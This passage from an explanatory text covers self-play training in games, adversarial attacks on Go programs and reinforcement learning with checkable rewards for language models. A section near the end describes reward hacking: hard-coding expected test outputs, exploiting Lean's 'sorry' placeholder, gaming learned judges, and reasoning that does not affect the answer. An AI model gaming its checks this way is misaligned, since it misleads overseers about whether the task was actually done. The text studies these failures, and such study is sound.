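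As in pretraining, the slope for each move's score is the network's probability minus the target, which gives 0.42 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.18 for C. If an update could change the outputs directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise B from 30% to 32% and *v* from 0.10 to 0.28, and the loss would fall to 1.63. A real update changes parameters that every position shares, so it also affects the network's outputs for similar positions.

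The result of a single game is a noisy training target for a position, because the winner may have played badly there and recovered later. Much of that noise averages out over millions of positions. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

### What the training runs produced

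Strength in these games is usually measured in Elo points. A lead of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time.

| Run | Training time | Games against itself | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
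| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before playing itself, beat top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi. AlphaZero's short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

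The same algorithm worked for all three games, but each needed its own training run. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post, describes a 2017 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, speculated that competition between similar agents could produce general intelligence, as competition within tribes may have done in early humans. The post's author knew of no proof that self-play generalises beyond closed domains such as these games.

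### Why the program keeps improving

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, so the games stay even however strong it gets. Even games are more useful for learning. A beginner who plays a champion loses almost every game, whichever moves the beginner tries, so the results hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits on average.

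Search also gives the network better moves to learn from than the network would choose alone. When Silver and colleagues tested the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but only 3,055 when it played the network's top-ranked move without searching. During training, the network learns some of what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds moves that the previous one missed.

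Lookahead search can train the network with no knowledge beyond the rules. It helps even when the network is poor, because some continuations reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. The network then learns to judge positions near the end better, followed by earlier ones.

The network stops improving when the search no longer finds better moves than the network does, as must happen once play is perfect. It can also stop improving earlier if it is too small to learn what the search finds.

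### What compute buys, and where the curves flatten

Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using about 200 AlphaZero models that played Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Hex suits this because an existing program plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the highest possible playing strength is known.

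On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. With very little compute, the models played no better than random. The best models then gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. Adding one to the board's width and height multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

On the sloping part, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same ratio appears in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training on Hex amounts to sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

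On fixed hardware, total compute grows in proportion to training time. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the second day of training adds 150 points, the third 88 and the fourth 62. The feedback loop therefore fits the "shrinking gains" pattern, and a steady rise in Elo requires exponentially more compute.

The gains don't compound in Elo or in the odds of winning, even though each generation of the program trains the next. The odds matter because Elo is a logarithmic scale, which might hide compounding. If twice the compute gives odds of two to one, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow roughly in proportion to compute. Each day of training then adds about the same amount to those odds, which is a smaller and smaller percentage. The feedback between generations keeps additional compute useful.

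*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, and notes that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. If the same law holds for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times bigger would have played better after the same training time. That is uncertain because those games are much larger. In chess, there may also be little room left to improve, since many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish.

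Jones also found that training compute can replace search compute. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training let a program reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, for example 20 positions per move instead of 300. This trade-off ends once the program searches only one position per move. Because search is repeated at every move while training is done only once, extra training makes most sense for a program that will play many games.

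### The conditions

AlphaZero needs exact rules, because its search has to compute the position each move leads to. MuZero removed part of this requirement by learning to predict what its moves would do, but it still trained on games with real results. Simulating a game must take little enough compute that tens of millions can be played. Each game must also have an unambiguous winner, or the network has no result *z* to learn from. Human Go players agree at the end which stones are dead, so Silver and colleagues trained with a stricter scoring system that a computer can apply by itself.

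The remaining condition is that the game has two players and is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, with equal chances for each option. A program that finds such a strategy by playing itself needs no knowledge of its future opponents. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough compute and memory.

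Three later projects relaxed some of these conditions.

### Dota 2: long games and hidden information

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system trained to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The game has exact rules and a clear winner, and the teams' interests are opposed. But each team sees only part of the map, and a game takes about 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves in Go. At each step, OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

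The program had no tree search to learn from, and the final result was little help in judging any one of 20,000 decisions. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate events, such as collecting resources, based on their own knowledge of the game. They also wrote rules by hand for which items to buy, and used only 17 of the 117 characters. In a fifth of the training games, the opponent was an older version of the program.

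In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although its opponents abandoned almost half of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, a total of 42 times.

Training took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 used. It also needed a constant supply of new games, because old games record the choices of a weaker player. Using each piece of game data two or three times halved the speed of learning early in training, whereas pretraining tolerates repetition much better.

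Berner and colleagues later trained a new version from scratch with their final code and settings. It used about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. Self-play had made the original better at Dota 2, but the new version needed less compute because the engineers had learned from training the original and no longer had to adapt a half-trained network to each change.

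### StarCraft: strategies that go round in circles

In StarCraft II, a strategy game about building an economy and an army, strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. A program that trains only against its latest self can cycle through these strategies forever, beating its previous version each time without improving overall. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues addressed this in DeepMind's AlphaStar by training a league of programs (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

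The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and past members of the league. They played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, since their role was to expose weaknesses so that the main agents could learn to fix them.

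In smaller tests, plain self-play reached almost the same Elo as a mixture of self-play and past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but it forgot much more. Its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. An Elo rating against a fixed set of opponents can therefore fail to show forgetting. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824.

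AlphaStar also needed human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Each agent therefore began by imitating human players, and training penalised it for drifting too far from human play. A test version trained without any human data scored 149 on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

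After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official servers, but it didn't surpass people as clearly as AlphaZero did. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so the matches didn't test whether someone could study it and learn to exploit it.

### Diplomacy: when players have to cooperate

Self-play has a deeper problem with cooperation. Two copies of a program learning to drive towards each other on an empty road might both learn to keep left, which works until they meet someone who keeps right. More training won't help, because the convention already works for the copies.

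Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who form and break alliances, has many such conventions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human data on the version in which players cannot talk. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, which shows that the enormous number of possible moves wasn't the obstacle. In the full game, how well a program did depended on the other players. A program based on human play lost badly among DORA players, but a single DORA among human-like programs did no better than average.

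Self-play can also reach superhuman level with more than two players, as it did in six-player poker, where cooperation matters little. But in Diplomacy, a program has to predict what people will actually do, as Meta AI explained when it introduced Cicero, which plays the version with conversation. Cicero combined planning and RL with a language model, and inferred the other players' intentions from their messages. By using human data again, it scored more than double the human average in 40 online games and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022).

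### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go meets every condition, yet self-play still left a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

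The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely.

The next adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's compute, found a weakness in KataGo's understanding of the game. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just one move before the capture. More search helped only a little:

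| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. AlphaStar's league was meant to break this kind of circle. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's trick from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The trick worked even when the bot started with nine handicap stones.

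KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the old design made large rings hard to detect.

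| Repair | Win rate of a newly trained attack | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, version of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Training from ring positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, another attack | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

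All but the first of these attacks used rings. The 91% attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating positions to stop it recapturing. The repairs made attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But the repaired programs couldn't defend against variants of the ring attack, which a person who has seen one such attack can do easily.

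Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. KataGo trains against copies of itself that misjudge rings in the same way, so its training games rarely include the attacks that would show why rings are dangerous. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem. Leagues like AlphaStar's might also help, but they would need more compute.

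Training against many more attacks is another option, but finding them takes a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an attacker first. If a similar method worked on Go, this kind of repair could take much less compute.

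## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Some problems given to language models have results nearly as clear as who won a game of Go. For example, a sum has one right answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to turn a pretrained language model into a reasoning model. People have to supply the problems and a check that is hard to pass without solving them, but they don't have to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

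### One question, eight answers

The best-documented algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, *r*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
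3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

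| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however much compute the attempts used.

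The update itself resembles pretraining. There, the loss for each token is −ln *p*, and the token is one that a person wrote. At the start of a GRPO update, the slopes are those of −A ln *p*, and the token is one that the model wrote. Say the model gave some token a probability of 0.8. In a correct answer from the group of eight, the slope for that token's score is 1.73 × (0.8 − 1) ≈ −0.35, so training raises the score. In a wrong answer, it is −0.58 × (0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.12, so training lowers it. (Averaging over the group then shrinks both numbers.)

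Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a blunder that the model later corrected or to a sound first step in an answer that later went wrong. This is the same credit assignment problem as in backgammon, and GRPO deals with it by training on many answers. Over thousands of questions, helpful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so on balance they are reinforced.

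The older algorithm, PPO, tackles the problem more directly by training a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, much as AlphaZero's network estimates who will win. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's mean reward instead. In the paper's comparison on a mathematics test, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is simpler and needs less computation.

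The full formula also has two brakes. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The two probabilities diverge because each batch of answers is used for several updates. Clipping keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so if ε is 0.2, there is no further benefit to making a good answer more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for this. Both constraints were loose in DeepSeek's main runs. The team set ε to 10 for DeepSeek-R1 after finding that a low value removed the training signal for many tokens, and they replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

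### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to test how far this method goes by itself. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it no worked solutions. They prompted it to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to using the markers. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

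Over that run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also got much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often. The team describe a sudden rise in "wait" as an "aha moment". But the rise came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length, which made both length and accuracy jump. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the change.

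Some of the test problems may have been in the model's training data. The team removed from the pretraining data about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but they acknowledge that their filter would miss a paraphrase. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it came out after training. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 75% of it.

The gains were narrow. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, down from 58.6% for the base model. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand tidied-up solutions, ran RL, and sampled many new solutions from the resulting model. They kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, trained the base model on the whole set, and ran RL again.

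A check determined which of the model's outputs went back into training, and synthetic data needs this kind of sorting. It is less clear how much a second round adds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, barely above R1-Zero. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2,029, up from R1-Zero's 1,444, but so much else had changed that recycling outputs can't explain the whole gain.

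### Why RL needs a pretrained model

GRPO can only reinforce something the model already produces occasionally. A network with random parameters that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would produce a particular string of five tokens about once in 3 × 10²² attempts, whereas R1-Zero's whole training run had 5.3 million attempts.

Pretraining makes correct answers frequent enough for RL to learn from. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success 93% of the time. At a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, and at 0.01% it is about one group in 600. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether RL creates new abilities or makes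 existing ones more reliable.

A weak starting model may not improve at all. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. But some small models do improve. Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after the team applied RL to it, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training.

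That experiment also answered the suspicion that R1-Zero's reasoning style came from OpenAI's models, whose answers appeared on web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before there were any reasoning models to copy.

AlphaZero needed no pretraining, because even random play produces a winner. DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's tree search on text, but gave up on using it for training. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the team couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

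### o1, the first public product

OpenAI released a reasoning model before DeepSeek did but published much less about it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day. GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, while o1-preview, the version people could use, scored 44.6%.

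OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and with more time to think about each problem. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step up in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. These improvements therefore belong in the "bought gains" row. The announcement describes the method as large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought, but doesn't specify the algorithm, tasks or reward. One can reasonably guess that o1's training resembled R1-Zero's, but DeepSeek's paper isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained o1.

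### AlphaProof and the proof checker

DeepSeek's verifier checked only final answers, and the team left out proofs because they are hard to mark. Lean, a language for writing mathematics, allows stricter verification of proofs because a small core program checks every step.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, which applies the AlphaZero method to Lean, seven weeks before o1. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a short Lean command called a tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The program loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest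 branch counts, so two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics give a score of −5 instead of −8. This encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Search works here partly because Lean applies each tactic, or proof step, and returns the exact state of the proof that results, much as the rules of chess determine the position after each move. AlphaProof still needed pretraining on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then training on 300,000 examples of steps from human proofs.

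AlphaProof also needed many problems to train on, because every theorem is a new starting position, whereas all games of Go start from the same empty board. People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, often in many versions, which produced some 80 million statements. A translation that didn't match the original problem did little harm, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

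For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it is given the question. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on those before returning to the original.

| Compute per problem (Google's TPU chips) | Past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems solved | Putnam (undergraduate contest) problems solved |
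|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, practising on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, practising on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times the compute of the second and solves about 15 percentage points more of each set. These figures leave out geometry, which AlphaProof didn't attempt.

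At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, while the contestants had hours, and experts translated the problems into Lean by hand.

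### Mathematics in 2026

An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 mathematics olympiad problems without a proof checker. It solved five of the six problems with proofs written in ordinary language, which former medallists graded, according to The Decoder. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI's models were solving mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model then turned each argument into a proof that Lean could check. In September, a stronger internal model settled one of the Millennium Prize problems by proving that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can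 break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished work by outside mathematicians.

The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI posted results for about one in eleven of the problems tried. The release, accompanied by OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, includes Lean proofs for some of the results. Chen's (2026) *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean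 proof may contain errors.

The evidence that RLVR produced all these results is indirect. OpenAI has described the 2025 olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning system built with RL and not specifically trained on olympiad problems. Critics quoted by The Decoder objected that the company hadn't disclosed the architecture, training data or costs. One of the model's developers told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models did best when the answer was a single number that could be checked, and that proofs are harder to evaluate. Another developer, asked about the training process, gave a general description of RL. OpenAI identifies the model behind the October manuscripts as "an internal frontier model", so it is unclear how much of its ability came from verifiable rewards and how much from better pretraining or other methods.

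The Lean proofs also matter for training, because a model that can translate its own research into Lean could, in principle, earn an automatic reward for a proof that few people are qualified to judge. Someone would still have to confirm that the Lean statement matched the question, since Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given.

### Who makes the problems

A training environment is a problem packaged with an automatic way to score answers and any tools the model needs to work on it. For an arithmetic problem, it can be a question and a stored answer. For a software task, it includes the broken program, a computer to run it on, and tests.

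Much of the supply of checkable problems comes from work that people did for other reasons. Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bugs from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 15,000 logic problems, some of which a program generated. The GitHub bugs came with tests, but programming contest sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had to make its own. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs for 7,655 problems. The team then checked the tests against thousands of programmers' old submissions, throwing out tests that gave wrong results on correct solutions and then keeping sets that caught incorrect ones.

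Researchers outside the companies share environments such as ReasoningGym, which has more than 100 kinds of puzzle, each with a scoring rule. Lean's mathematical library, which AlphaProof depends on, is also a collaborative project.

RL has achieved less where environments are slow or scarce. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the large-scale reasoning RL (79.8% against 39.2%). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, the gap was much smaller (49.2% against 42.0%). DeepSeek attributes this to having done little RL on software tasks, because their tests take a long time to run.

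Environments also become less useful as the model improves. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 answers are entirely correct, and it learns nothing from them. A Go program avoids this because its opponent improves at the same rate, whereas an arithmetic problem never gets harder. RLVR has a feedback loop, since a better model solves harder problems and learns from the solutions, but the loop weakens without a supply of harder problems. So far, those have mostly come from people, or from models translating and varying what people wrote.

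### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier checks something narrower than what its designer wants, and a model that exploits the difference is said to be reward hacking. For instance, a model told to write a sorting program could pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected outputs and printing them. RL will reinforce that solution as readily as a program that sorts, and more readily if the program that sorts is harder to find.

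Even a proof checker can have loopholes. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets mathematicians leave a gap in a proof to fill in later. If AlphaProof had been rewarded for proofs containing "sorry", it could have "proved" any statement in one step. Hubert and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any tactic that used the placeholder.

A more ordinary weakness of multiple-choice questions is that they reward lucky guesses. Eight blind guesses at a question with four options will get two right on average, and GRPO then gives each lucky answer, and the reasoning before it, an advantage of +1.73. The luck averages out over many questions, but it adds noise to training and doesn't discourage guessing on questions the model can't solve.

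Learned judges are easier to exploit than automatic checks. For part of DeepSeek-R1's training, the reward came from a separate model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful. Guo and colleagues found that this reward rose during training while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces programming problems. They therefore used the reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

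Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured a problem related to reward hacking, in which the model answers correctly but its written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 ReasoningGym tasks, rewarding it for correct answers. Then they cut off its written reasoning at every point and made it answer immediately. If an early cut didn't change the probability of the final answer, the model had effectively determined that answer before it began reasoning.

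Training raised accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the reasoning came to have less effect on the answer. On 18 it ended up with almost none. In some tasks that involve rearranging a grid of numbers, the model found shortcuts, and its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with none of the steps worked out. The reasoning reliably came to have more effect only on tasks where accuracy had risen by over 50 points. As a check, the team also trained a version of the model to answer directly. On the tasks where the reasoning had little effect, this version did about as well or better.

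This is milder than faking a test result, since the answers were correct, and a larger model on harder problems may have no such shortcut. But it is a problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: training on a few good worked examples before RL, or adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and lets a second model work it out. The second remedy matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, so the empty reasoning had brought no benefit in their experiments.

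## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

RL on problems with checkable answers makes language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. Some think pretraining has already taught the model how to solve the problems, and RL only makes it do so more reliably. If so, the gains end once the model reliably solves every problem that pretraining taught it how to solve. Others think RL builds skills the pretrained model didn't have. The gains could then compound, because the new skills could let the model solve harder problems, and training on those could build more skills.

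### Many attempts at one problem

Much of the evidence comes from letting a model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A model that almost always fails a problem may therefore still be able to solve it.

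A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and training can raise it for small *k* while lowering it for large *k*. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The score for a single attempt has almost tripled, but the model can no longer solve B at all.

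### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with RL-trained versions on six mathematics tests, and made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In one training run, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered it with 256 attempts.

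On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. With all six algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL hadn't made full use of the base model's existing abilities. By contrast, a distilled Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, kept a clearly higher pass@*k* than its base model as the number of attempts, *k*, grew.

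A smaller test suggests the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

These results are good evidence that ordinary RL runs on small and medium-sized models mostly make existing solutions more frequent. The loss of rarer solutions may be due more to the usual training method than to RL itself. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, and it samples common solutions far more often than rare ones. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changed the optimiser to favour parameters at which small changes hardly affect the reward. Compared with standard RL, this raised pass@256 and left single-attempt accuracy about the same.

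### Building skills from simpler ones

Nobody outside the developer knows which solutions to an ordinary benchmark were in the pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, *f* might reverse a string and *g* double its last letter, so that g(f(abc)) is "cbaa". They taught a model the separate functions, then used RL on problems that combined them. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. It could also combine operations in a different task if it already knew them individually. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

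However, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on the separate functions alone made the model excellent at each one but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that pass@k comparisons like Yue's are misleading because the base models already did well on the chosen tasks, which left RL little to add at large *k*.

Other experiments suggest that RL needs a few successful combinations of skills to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve problems with three to five parts if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those, RL didn't improve the model, even though it could do each part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that never solved a five-step string problem during RL, so it never received a reward. After a short round of supervised training on combined examples, only 77% of which had fully correct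 labels, RL improved the model steadily.

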